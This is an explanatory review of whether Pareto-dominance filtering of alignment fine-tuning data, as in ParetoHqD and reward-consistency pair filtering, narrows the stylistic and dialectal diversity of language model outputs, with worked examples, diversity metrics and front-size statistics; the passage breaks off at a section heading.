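# Does filtering fine-tuning data for dominance shrink the behavioural diversity of aligned models?

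## What a dominance filter keeps, and how diversity is measured

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous general corpus. Its developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is called alignment when it aims to make the model behave as its users and developers want. The examples vary considerably in quality, so developers usually filter them before fine-tuning.

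A dominance filter discards an example only when some other example scores at least as well on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Responses that do better on one criterion often do worse on another. A very cautious answer to a medical question, for example, may be harmless but nearly useless. The filter can take both criteria into account without adding the scores up and cutting the examples with the lowest totals.

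If the examples a dominance filter discards share a dialect, a tone or a point of view, a model that learns from the remainder may give answers that sound much the same. No published study appears to have tested this directly by comparing samples from a model fine-tuned on dominance-filtered data with samples from an otherwise identical model fine-tuned on unfiltered data. The evidence comes from related work: alignment methods that use such filters, evolutionary algorithms that select by dominance, and measurements of diversity after ordinary fine-tuning.

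### What fine-tuning does with its examples

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides present-day post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Dominance filters act on the data for the first two. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model sees a prompt x with an example response y and adjusts its parameters to make that response more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The quantity it minimises, averaged over the examples, is

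L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

This loss trains the model to match how often each kind of answer appears in the examples, as well as what the answers contain. If a quarter of the example answers to a prompt are in dialect, the loss is lowest when the model answers that prompt in dialect a quarter of the time. If the filter removes those answers, the loss is lowest when the model never uses dialect there.

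A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a proxy for how much people would like the response. It is trained on preference pairs, in which annotators have marked one of two responses to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual training loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Developers who care about several criteria can use one reward model for each. The scores in a dominance filter generally come from such models, so the filter favours the kinds of responses that those models score highly.

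In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model toward high scores. A penalty of strength β holds it near the model it started from. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the standard form of the best possible outcome, with p₀ for the starting model:

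p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If two responses start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them one point higher, the tuned model produces that response 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. At the lower β, the other response almost never appears. Preference tuning can therefore narrow a model's outputs without any filter, so narrow outputs are not, on their own, evidence that the filter reduced diversity.

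Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the starting model and lowering that of the rejected one. Because the pairs are the only training signal, a response that appears in none of them has no direct influence on the model. If a response appears only on the rejected side, training only works to lower its probability.

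### The filters

Example A dominates example B, written A ≻ B, when A scores at least as high as B on every criterion and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of examples that no other example dominates. A front filter keeps the examples on or near the front. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that fine-tunes on such examples. It selects them by collecting the front, removing it from the set, finding the front of what is left, and repeating until the collection is large enough.

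A pair filter applies the same test to preference data and keeps a pair only if the chosen response dominates the rejected one. It discards conflicting pairs, such as those in which one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless.

The natural comparison for both is the scalar filter, which scores each example by a weighted sum of the criteria and keeps the top k. Most alignment pipelines also collapse the criteria at a later stage. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of alignment data, describes a single reward or a binary label as standard practice and criticises it for hiding context-dependent trade-offs.

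Eight responses to one prompt can illustrate how the filters work. Each is scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Four are in formal prose, two in plain conversational English and two in a dialect.

| Response | Style | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | formal | 9 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| B | formal | 8 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| C | formal | 7 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
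| D | formal | 4 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| E | plain | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| F | dialect | 6 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| G | plain | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| H | dialect | 3 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

The front filter keeps A, B, C and D. From A to D, each response is less helpful and more harmless than the one before, and no response in the pool beats any of them on both. The filter removes E, F and G, which C dominates, and H, which D dominates. It therefore keeps every available trade-off but removes both minority styles.

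With equal weights and room for four responses, the scalar filter keeps B, C, D and E. It drops A, the most helpful and least safe response, but keeps one plain answer. With the weight on helpfulness doubled, the filter keeps A instead of D and still keeps E.

Scalar filters can miss responses that front filters keep. If the pool contains only A, D and G, nothing dominates G, because it beats A on harmlessness and D on helpfulness. Yet no choice of weights ranks G first, because G lies inside the straight line from A to D. Gu and colleagues call a front that bends inward like this concave, and point out that a weighted sum reaches only its endpoints. Scalar filters therefore miss a compromise like G, which many users might want.

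The pair filter keeps only seven of the 28 possible pairs among the eight responses: C beats E, F and G; D beats H; E beats F and G; F beats G. The other 21 conflict. A and B appear in no surviving pair, so the model gets no signal about the helpful end of the range. Every rejected response is plain or dialect, and C and D are never rejected.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the first of these problems in general terms, noting that pairs on which two reward functions agree contain none of the meaningful trade-offs between them. A pair filter discards more data the more often its criteria disagree. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured disagreement by having two reward models rank the same responses from an SFT-only model. The reward models systematically disagreed on dialogue, and their agreement on summaries of Reddit posts was close to chance (50%).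 A pair filter would therefore keep about half the summary pairs and a smaller share of the dialogue pairs.

A dominance filter discards far more pairs as the number of criteria grows. If K criteria were independent and never tied, the filter would keep a random pair with probability 2 × (1/2)ᴷ, which is one in two for two criteria and one in 16,384 for fifteen. Real criteria overlap, so the loss is milder in practice. *STAGE* (2026), which aligns a model to fifteen criteria, still reports fewer than 2,000 usable training samples from sixteen responses to each of 20,000 prompts, after strict filtering and some further sampling constraints.

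A front filter keeps more examples as the number of criteria grows. It removes an example only if another one matches or beats it on all fifteen criteria, which will rarely happen in a pool of sixteen. Both dominance filters therefore fail when there are many criteria, the front filter because it keeps almost everything and the pair filter because it keeps almost nothing.

### What the example assumes

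Formal prose takes all four places on the front because the example is set up to give it the best scores. Suppose the same eight pairs of scores belonged to different styles, with A, D, E and F formal, B and G plain, and C and H in dialect. The front filter would still keep A to D, but these would now be two formal responses, one plain and one in dialect, the same proportions as in the full pool. The scalar filter would still choose B, C, D and E, which would have the same mix. All three styles would now appear on the rejected side of the surviving pairs.

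Chance can still remove a style from a small pool. If style were unrelated to score, a filter that kept four of eight responses would drop both dialect responses about one time in five (15 of the 70 possible selections). With thousands of examples, chance has little effect, and any large change in the mix of styles would reflect a real link between style and score.

A link can also favour the front filter. If H scored 1 and 10 instead of 3 and 8, its sum would still be 11 and the scalar filter would still drop it. But H would now be the most harmless response in the pool, so nothing would dominate it and the front filter would keep it. Filtering by dominance is therefore more likely than filtering by a weighted sum to keep a minority style that excels at one thing, and less likely to keep one that comes a close second at everything.

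Findings are mixed on whether real reward models link style to score. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on matched texts in white mainstream English and African American Language. When rule-based software had produced the African American Language versions, all 17 models scored the mainstream text higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On pairs written by people, six models scored the mainstream text higher, nine scored the African American Language text higher, and two showed no significant difference. The software's versions may have scored lower partly because they were awkward, since reviewers rated translations of that kind only moderately natural.

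Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, held the answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. Across ten reward models, the preference between dialects was small and its direction depended on the task. It favoured standard English for algorithm problems and slightly favoured African American English for logic and planning. Because only the prompts varied, this is only indirect evidence of how a response's dialect affects its score. Together, the studies suggest that the rigged example could occur with some reward models and some kinds of text, but they don't show that it is typical.

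### Measuring diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's responses to one prompt differ when it answers the prompt again and again. The simplest measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses coincide. If response type i has probability pᵢ, then

c = Σ pᵢ².

Its inverse, 1/c, is the effective number of distinct responses, meaning the number of equally likely types that would give the same c. Ecologists apply the same formula to species and call it the inverse Simpson index. The analyst decides what counts as coinciding. Exact repetition makes sense for answers to a survey question. For longer text, Skobelev and colleagues instead score similarity between 0 and 1 and take the expected similarity of two responses.

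Two of the eight responses coincide if they share a style. The full pool has proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so c = 0.375 and the effective number of styles is 1/c = 2.67. The scalar filter leaves proportions of 3/4 and 1/4, which gives an effective number of 1.6. The front filter leaves only one style. If it also keeps the second layer, it adds E and H, and the effective number rises to 2. The number of layers kept can therefore affect diversity as much as the choice of filter.

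Most work on free text uses embeddings instead of categories. An embedding model turns each response into a vector e, placed so that similar texts point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as their similarity. The mean pairwise distance over n responses is

D = 1 − (2 / n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities differently. It collects them in an n × n matrix, divides by n, finds the eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1, and treats them as if they were probabilities:

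VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi Score of n responses is 1 when they are all identical and n when they have nothing in common. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced the measure and proves that, for wholly dissimilar items, it reduces to the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. The order-2 score, 1/Σλᵢ², generalizes the inverse collision probability to items that can be partly alike.

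Setting similarity to 1 within a style and 0 between styles gives these values for the running example:

| Pool | Collision probability | Effective number | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.375 | 2.67 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Front filter, two layers | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.38 |
| Scalar filter | 0.625 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Front filter, one layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

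The measures agree on the order here, but they can give different results. For example, if eight responses form two groups of four, identical within a group and completely different across groups, their mean pairwise distance is 0.57 and their Vendi score is 2. If every pair of the eight is instead at a distance of 0.57, the mean is the same but the Vendi score is 5.3.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items. Each series of collections varied only one property, which was the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories lay. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure of the 21, did tolerably on simulated points, but its correlation with the true order fell by about half on real sentences. They advise against using it. The Vendi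 score did better on all three properties, though no measure responded to only one of them.

In pair-filtered data, measuring the diversity of only the chosen responses can miss the pressure against minority styles, which comes from the rejected responses. Of the seven chosen responses in the example, four are formal, two plain and one dialect. That gives an effective number of 2.3, close to the full pool's 2.67.

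### Words, meanings and style

Some measures work on wording alone. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different word sequences in a set of responses and divides by the number to expect by chance. With U distinct sequences out of T in total, and a vocabulary of size V,

EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)).

The division corrects for length, since longer responses contain more distinct sequences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, computed both EAD and mean pairwise embedding distance for one open model's answers to creative-writing prompts, before and after post-training. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became much more alike even though their wording became much more varied, so measuring EAD alone would have suggested that diversity had increased.

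The error can also run in the other direction, which is more worrying for minority styles. Yang used a general-purpose embedding model to compare standard English texts with dialect versions of the same content. The similarity was 0.92 for a collection rewritten by hand and above 0.98 for one converted by a rule-based system, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. These similarities give a standard sentence and its dialect twin a Vendi score between 1.06 and 1.18, so the measure counts the two as barely more than one response. A filter could therefore remove every dialect example from a dataset and hardly change a meaning-based score.

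Su and colleagues conclude that the embedding has to match the kind of diversity being measured. The style-sensitive embedding they tried could not detect differences in topic, and a topic-sensitive one can't be assumed to detect differences in style.

### Two other uses of the same words

In work on several objectives at once, "diversity" often means how widely the solutions spread over the scores, which is better called objective-space diversity. Gu and colleagues use "good diversity" in this sense, to mean that their family of fine-tuned models covers many different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. A common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of score space that the solutions dominate. Measured from (0, 0), the eight responses have a hypervolume of 60. The front filter never changes this value, because it removes only dominated examples, which add nothing to the region.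 The scalar filter's selection has a hypervolume of 58. Hypervolume therefore shows no loss from the front filter, even though the filter cut three styles to one in this example.

"Collapse" also has two meanings. Mode collapse, as Skobelev and colleagues define it, means that a model's responses repeat or resemble one another more often than responses from the population it should represent. The "collapse rate" that Gu and colleagues report instead counts degenerate responses, which are those shorter than five words or in which a phrase of up to four words occurs more than three times. A model that gives the same excellent paragraph every time has total mode collapse but a collapse rate of zero, while one that gets stuck on a different phrase each time has a high collapse rate but no mode collapse.

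### Three different harms

Mode collapse is a common first concern about dominance filters, but its definition doesn't specify which population the model should represent. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's, so a ratio above 1 means collapse. They also prove a limit on how far apart the two probabilities can be once the model fits its target closely. A model that learns the front-filtered pool perfectly has a ratio of 1 against that pool, so it shows no collapse. Against the original eight responses, its ratio is 1/0.375, or 2.67, and all of that narrowing comes from the filter. A study that used the filtered data as its target could not detect this harm.

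A model could lose a dialect or a viewpoint entirely even as its overall diversity rises. Its answers may vary in argument, structure and examples, for instance, but all be in formal prose. Karouzos and colleagues similarly distinguish distributional diversity, which is statistical spread, from representational diversity, which is the presence of different perspectives, and they say their measures detect only the spread. To find a missing style, one has to decide in advance which styles to look for and count them.

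Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance on inputs unlike the training data, or on the tasks the model already handles worst. Yang's tests on reasoning problems illustrate such a drop. Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points when the problems were written in African American English, and by at most 1.2 points when they were translated or had scrambled characters. Yang trained no models, so the tests show that the weakness exists but not what causes it. Brittleness concerns the questions a model receives more than the answers it gives, and it can occur separately from the other harms. A model could understand dialect easily but always answer in the same formal voice, or write fluently in a dozen registers but fail on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

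## Fine-tuning on examples near the Pareto front: ParetoHqD

The most direct use of a front filter in language-model alignment is ParetoHqD, which Gu and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It fine-tunes each model on about a hundred examples from the top layers of a dataset of 160,000. Gu and colleagues report less collapse and better diversity than with five rival methods. They use "collapse" to mean looping or very short replies, and "diversity" to mean how widely the reward scores of eleven separate models are spread. These results don't resolve the worry about front filters, because neither measures how much one model's answers vary.

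### Choosing a hundred examples

ParetoHqD trains a separate model for each preference ω, a set of weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness. First, a separate reward model for each criterion scores every example. The method then collects successive Pareto fronts until it has at least Nk/2 examples, where N is the number of preferences and k is the number of training examples for each. With 11 preferences and 100 examples each, the minimum is 550. Half of the 1,100 is enough because neighbouring preferences may share examples.

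From this pool, each preference gets the examples that lie closest to its own direction in score space. The direction is a ray:

W = r_min + ω ⊙ (r_max − r_min)

R(λ) = r_max + λ(W − r_max), for λ > 0.

Here r_max and r_min hold the highest and lowest score on each criterion, and ⊙ multiplies criterion by criterion. The ray starts at r_max, which usually no example reaches, and runs down through W. Along the ray, the shortfall on criterion i is λ(1 − ωᵢ) times that criterion's range. With weights of 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, the two shortfalls are therefore in the ratio 3 to 7, each measured as a fraction of its criterion's range. The training set consists of the k examples nearest the ray by straight-line distance.

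In the earlier example with eight responses, suppose the pool holds the first two layers (A, B, C, D, E and H) and each preference takes two examples.

| Preference | Nearest two | Their scores (helpful, harmless) | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | A, B | (9, 2), (8, 4) | formal, formal |
| Equal weights | E, C | (6, 6), (7, 6) | plain, formal |
| Harmlessness only | D, H | (4, 9), (3, 8) | formal, dialect |

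The three training sets together contain every style, but only the model for harmlessness is trained on dialect. The table also shows that dominance only determines which examples enter the pool. C dominates E, yet E comes first for equal weights because it lies slightly closer to the ray.

Supervised fine-tuning then runs for 200 steps of eight examples, so the model trains on each of its 100 examples 16 times. Gu and colleagues expect such a small set to cause some overfitting, so they add a second stage to counter it. The three new models with weights nearest to harmlessness only, helpfulness only and an equal split each answer 10,000 prompts. The method filters each batch of answers by the same procedure. Each of the 11 models then trains further on the 50 answers nearest its ray, taken from the batch that best fits its largest weight. This second stage is a single round of training on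 filtered model outputs, a practice developers can repeat many times.

### Hypervolume and the collapse rate

Gu and colleagues started from Llama-2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, and used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations annotators had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each fine-tuned model answered 2,000 test prompts, and its average rewards determined its position in score space.

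The rival methods handle preferences differently. Rewards-in-Context writes the desired reward scores into the prompt. MODPO adapts DPO to several weighted criteria, and MORLHF runs reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards. Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of models that each specialise in one criterion, while MOD combines such models' predictions token by token.

| Method | Preferences | Hypervolume | Collapse rate | GPU hours |
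|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.7526 | 7.03% | 56 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 0.6325 | 41.88% | 132 |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.5074 | 13.99% | 514 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 0.3777 | 35.39% | 2,273 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 0.3605 | 31.29% | 924 |
| MOD | 11 | 0.3545 | 49.71% | 924 |

With two criteria, hypervolume is the area that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point, and it depends heavily on the choice of that point. With the reference point at (0, 0), leaving out A cuts the hypervolume of the eight responses from 60 to 58. With the reference point at (3, 2), A adds nothing, so the scalar filter that drops it no longer appears to lose anything. *Which Preferences to Train On?* sets the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any compared method gets on each criterion, so adding one bad method to a comparison can change every hypervolume in it.

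Hypervolume also measures spread and quality together. A single response that scored 8 on both criteria would have a hypervolume of 64, more than the whole front from A to D. ParetoHqD's lead over Rewards-in-Context could therefore come from higher scores, wider coverage, or both. The plotted fronts suggest both. The comparison with MODPO and MORLHF is less even, because those two methods had only five preferences and an extra model can never reduce the hypervolume.

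The reward models that select ParetoHqD's training data also score its outputs. This gives it no special advantage over rivals that optimise the same rewards, but it makes the hypervolume weak evidence that people would prefer the answers. Later work on multi-objective alignment still measures results this way. For example, *Beyond Compromise* (2026) measures what it calls convergence and diversity using hypervolume and a related distance measure, both of which depend only on the reward scores.

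The collapse rate is computed from the text itself. Read literally, its rule about repeated phrases would flag any reply that uses "the" four times, so the actual code presumably checks for something narrower. A low rate is good, since a reply like "What? What? What?" is useless. But each reply is scored separately, so the rate cannot show whether the replies differ from one another.

### What lowers the collapse rate

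Gu and colleagues attribute the rival methods' collapse to weighted sums. Two examples with the same sum can make opposite trade-offs, and they argue that a model trained on both learns conflicting patterns. Their ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which matter, mostly supports a different explanation. They left out the second stage and compared ways of choosing data for the first.

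| Training data | Collapse rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original Llama-2 7B) | 18.63% |
| The full dataset, ranked by weighted sum | 35.74% |
| Top 100 by weighted sum | 6.74% |
| 100 from the Pareto layers, nearest the ray | 6.11% |

The run in the second row uses every example, so the ranking does not affect what the model sees. The collapse rate falls by 29.63 points between that row and the last, and training on the top 100 examples by weighted sum already achieves 29.00 of those points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from using a small, high-scoring set. The other 0.63 points amount to about 13 replies in 2,000, and Gu and colleagues do not report how much the rate varies between training runs. The second stage has a larger effect than the choice of filter, but it raises the collapse rate, from 6.11% to 7.03%.

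Gu and colleagues suggest that a smaller set contains fewer conflicts. Another possible explanation is that the full dataset contains many curt replies, which fine-tuning reproduces at about the same rate, and that reward models seldom give a two-word reply a top score. A run on 100 random examples would separate the effect of size from the effect of high scores, but the ablation doesn't include one.

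The few answers that Gu and colleagues print give a faint hint about output diversity. Two come from the model with weights of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, replying to a user who plans extortion and another who wants to steal credit card details. Both replies decline, recommend a different plan in life, and continue with "Here are some resources for" and a pair of web links. Two replies are too few to establish that the model's outputs lack diversity, and refusals tend to sound alike anyway. Still, one would expect a model trained 16 times on the same hundred examples to reuse a template, and the collapse rate cannot detect this.

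### The trade-offs that a weighted sum loses

ParetoHqD has a clearer advantage over the scalar filter in the range of trade-offs it covers. The front of the HH-RLHF scores bulges outward, so a weighted sum can in principle reach every part of it, but the two methods still select different data. Among the eight responses, C and D tie at 13 under equal weights, although C is balanced and D is far more harmless than helpful. The scalar filter would train the balanced model on both, while ParetoHqD would use C and E, which have nearly the same scores. On the real data, Gu and colleagues found that the scalar filter's top 100 were scattered across score space and that the lists for different preferences overlapped heavily. The resulting models performed similarly, while those trained on the Pareto selection differed more from one another.

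Gu and colleagues then built a subset of HH-RLHF whose front bends inward. The scalar filter chose no example from the bend for any preference, and its models left that region of the front empty. ParetoHqD found examples there because its rays pass through the bend. In a pool of only A, D and G, where no choice of weights ranks the compromise G first, the ray for equal weights passes 0.9 units from G and 4.1 from both A and D. It is unclear how often scalar filters lose trade-offs in this way, since the researchers had to construct the inward bend themselves.

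*CRAFT* (2026) searches for prompts that are both accurate and cheap. It too rejects selection by a fixed weighted score, citing "scalarization collapse". It sorts candidate prompts into successive fronts. When the last front has more candidates than there are places left, it picks those that lie far apart in accuracy and cost, so here too the filter protects only diversity of scores.

A method may increase diversity across models while reducing it within each one. ParetoHqD makes its eleven models differ by training each on responses with closely matching scores, whereas the scalar filter gives each model a mixture. If responses with similar scores also tend to read alike, each ParetoHqD model would vary its answers less than its scalar counterpart, even if the eleven together produced a wider range. A user who talks to only one of them would notice only that its answers were less varied.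 But similar scores may well not imply similar text. C and E differ in style despite their similar scores, and two reward scores leave out most of what makes one text differ from another.

### How many examples a front holds

ParetoHqD needs successive layers because a single front can be tiny. Suppose n examples have scores on two criteria that are independent and never tie. Sort them from best to worst on the first criterion. The example in place i is on the front only if its second score beats those of all the examples above it. Each of the first i examples is equally likely to have the highest second score, so the probability is 1/i, and the expected size of the front is

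Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

Baryshnikov's *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* describes the same correspondence between a front and the record-breaking values in a random sequence. For 160,000 examples, the formula gives about 13 points on the front.

With three criteria, the example in place i is on the front if no example above it beats it on both remaining criteria, which means it is on the two-criterion front of the first i examples. That front holds Hᵢ examples on average, so the probability is Hᵢ/i, and summing this over 160,000 examples gives an average front of about 80. *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2005) gives the general rule, which repeats this step for each further criterion. For a fixed number of criteria d, the front's average size grows with the number of examples n roughly as (ln n)ᵈ⁻¹/(d − 1)!.

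Conflict between the criteria enlarges the front. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, model conflict by spreading the examples evenly over a triangle, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, where the scores add up to at most 1. Along the sloping upper edge, any gain on one criterion requires a loss on another, so neighbouring examples there rarely dominate each other. With two criteria and n examples, the expected size of the front is about √(πn) − 1. The table shows the results of both models for 160,000 examples.

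| Criteria | Front if independent | Front if conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 708 |
| 3 | 80 | 7,700 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 56,000 |

Baryshnikov shows that with two criteria and examples spread evenly over a polygon, the expected front can't grow at a rate between log n and √n. If the edge slopes the other way, so that the best examples on one criterion are also the best on the other, the expected front stops growing however large the dataset becomes. Real scores aren't spread so evenly. In HH-RLHF most examples have middling scores and few have very high ones, so its front probably contains far fewer than 708 examples even though helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Gu and colleagues say only that such examples are scarce. Repeated values shrink the front further, as Godfrey and colleagues point out, so ratings on a five-point scale would generally leave fewer examples on it than continuous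 reward scores.

Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that if the criteria are independent, a filter that keeps only the Pareto front stops removing anything at around 2 log₂ n criteria, where n is the number of examples. For 160,000 examples, the expected number of dominated examples falls below one at 35 criteria.

A very small selection can lose a minority style by chance alone. If a style accounts for 1% of the data and is unrelated to the scores, a random set of 13 examples would miss it 88% of the time, a set of 100 would miss it 37% of the time, and a set of 708 would almost never miss it. Each ParetoHqD model trains on 100 examples in its first stage, so it could easily lose a rare dialect even if the reward models were unbiased. Selecting the top 100 by weighted sum carries the same risk, because the risk comes from the size of the set and not from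 dominance.

### One front across many prompts

The eight responses in the example all answered one prompt, but ParetoHqD computes its Pareto fronts across the whole dataset. A good reply to a question about recipes can therefore eliminate the best available reply to a question about medication. Discarding a reply may also remove its prompt from the fine-tuning data, in which case the model loses training on a subject as well as on a way of writing about it.

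Computing a separate front for each prompt can cover far more prompts than computing a single front for the whole dataset. With 10,000 prompts and 16 responses each, scored on two independent criteria, separate fronts would keep an average of 3.4 responses per prompt, or about 34,000 examples in all, and would cover every prompt. A single front over all 160,000 examples would keep about 13 and cover at most that many prompts.

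In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) took the first approach with a single reward. Their method samples several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes on the best one, so no prompt drops out of the batch. They treat each prompt separately partly because the usual reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

Such training does not put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. Adding 3 to every score for one prompt would not change the training loss or that prompt's own front, but in a pooled front it could make the prompt's responses dominate hundreds of others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in reward scores lies between prompts. For six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, the share was 34% to 64%, while for the human ratings it was close to zero. People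 rated responses to longer prompts about as highly as the rest, but the reward models tended to give them lower scores, so a pooled filter that used such scores would tend to drop long prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the obvious remedy, subtracting each prompt's average score before filtering, lowered the quality of the selection. They kept the top 30% of responses from the original HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts. Subtracting the averages cut the mean human rating of the selected set by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts really had drawn better responses than others, and the correction selected more responses from the third of prompts with the worst ones. Keeping a wide range of prompts can therefore mean accepting weaker examples. In a preliminary test, they also tuned a small model on the raw selection and on the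 corrected one. The two selections shared only 30% of their combined examples, yet two AI judges had no clear preference between the resulting models. The judges compared helpfulness, so the variety of the answers could still have differed.

Better reward models might ease the conflict. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, and that these can make annotations more reliable because the differences in quality are larger on average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski similarly improved their selections by training reward models to match each prompt's average human rating.

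Evidence on how other filters affect coverage is mixed. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that random selection matched the full training set's distribution more closely than methods that choose examples by difficulty, on every dataset and at every selection size. A common safeguard, described in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), is to group examples into clusters and select some from each. A Pareto-front filter could do the same by computing a separate front for each cluster.

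*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) comes closest to directly testing a strict multi-criteria filter. Its filter requires several evaluators to agree about an example and keeps 1,871 of 54,236 candidates. The table compares these with a random subset of the same size. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another, and self-BLEU measures how much the texts overlap in wording, so higher self-BLEU means less diversity.

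| Set | Topic clusters covered | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 200 of 200 | 0.842 | 0.382 |
| Random subset | 187 of 200 | 0.827 | 0.401 |
| Filtered subset | 184 of 200 | 0.811 | 0.414 |

The filtered subset misses 16 topic clusters and the random subset misses 13, so keeping so few examples would by itself lose nearly as many clusters. The filter had more effect on wording, accounting for about half of the fall in distinct-2. ParetoHqD's ablation has no random subset as a control, and compared with this one, the extra narrowing from the filter looks small. But selecting examples on which evaluators agree is different from selecting examples on a Pareto front, and the table describes only the training data.

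No published study appears to have tested output diversity directly. A direct test would fine-tune one model on 100 examples from the Pareto front, another on the top 100 by weighted sum and a third on 100 chosen at random, then sample each model repeatedly on the same prompts. Based on Gu and colleagues' figures, training each model would take little more than half a GPU hour.

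## Keeping only preference pairs in which one response wins on every criterion

ParetoHqD fine-tunes a model to imitate the examples it selects. A pair filter selects comparisons, so it affects both what the model learns to write and what it learns to avoid. Developers use pair filters to keep training on one criterion from undoing progress on another. Two research groups report that a model scores better when it trains on pairs where the criteria agree, but a third reports that excluding pairs where the criteria disagree makes the model score worse. None of the three measured how much a tuned model's answers to the same prompt differ, so any conclusion about diversity has to be inferred from how the training works.

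### Reward Consistency Sampling

*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response scores strictly higher than the rejected one on every criterion. This is slightly stricter than dominance, which allows ties on some criteria. Even when the only criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness, 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 are not reward-consistent.

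Xu and colleagues first tried the rule as a plain filter. They tuned a Llama 3 model for harmlessness and then for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of rated responses. The harmless rate is the share of replies to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepts. The helpful win rate is how often GPT-4o judges the model's answer more helpful than one from the original SFT model.

| Pairs used in the second round | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
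|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but achieved only a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest there were too few of them. But the inconsistent pairs were also only part of the dataset, and they raised helpfulness more than the whole dataset did. More likely, much of what made answers more helpful here also made them less harmless, so the filter removed the gains in helpfulness along with the harm.

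Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) avoids this by building new pairs. For each prompt, it samples eight responses from the SFT model, adds the original two, and scores all ten on every criterion. It then keeps the reward-consistent pair with the largest gap. The gap is the difference in score on the newest criterion if developers are tuning for one criterion after another, or the difference in the weighted sum of scores if they are tuning for all of them at once.

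Among the eight responses in the earlier example, seven pairs satisfy dominance, but three of them tie on at least one criterion. The strict rule leaves four pairs: C over F, C over G, D over H, and E over G. With equal weights, RCS keeps C over G, which have sums of 13 and 10. The model would learn to prefer a formal response to a plain one, and neither dialect response would appear in that pair.

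### The gradient argument

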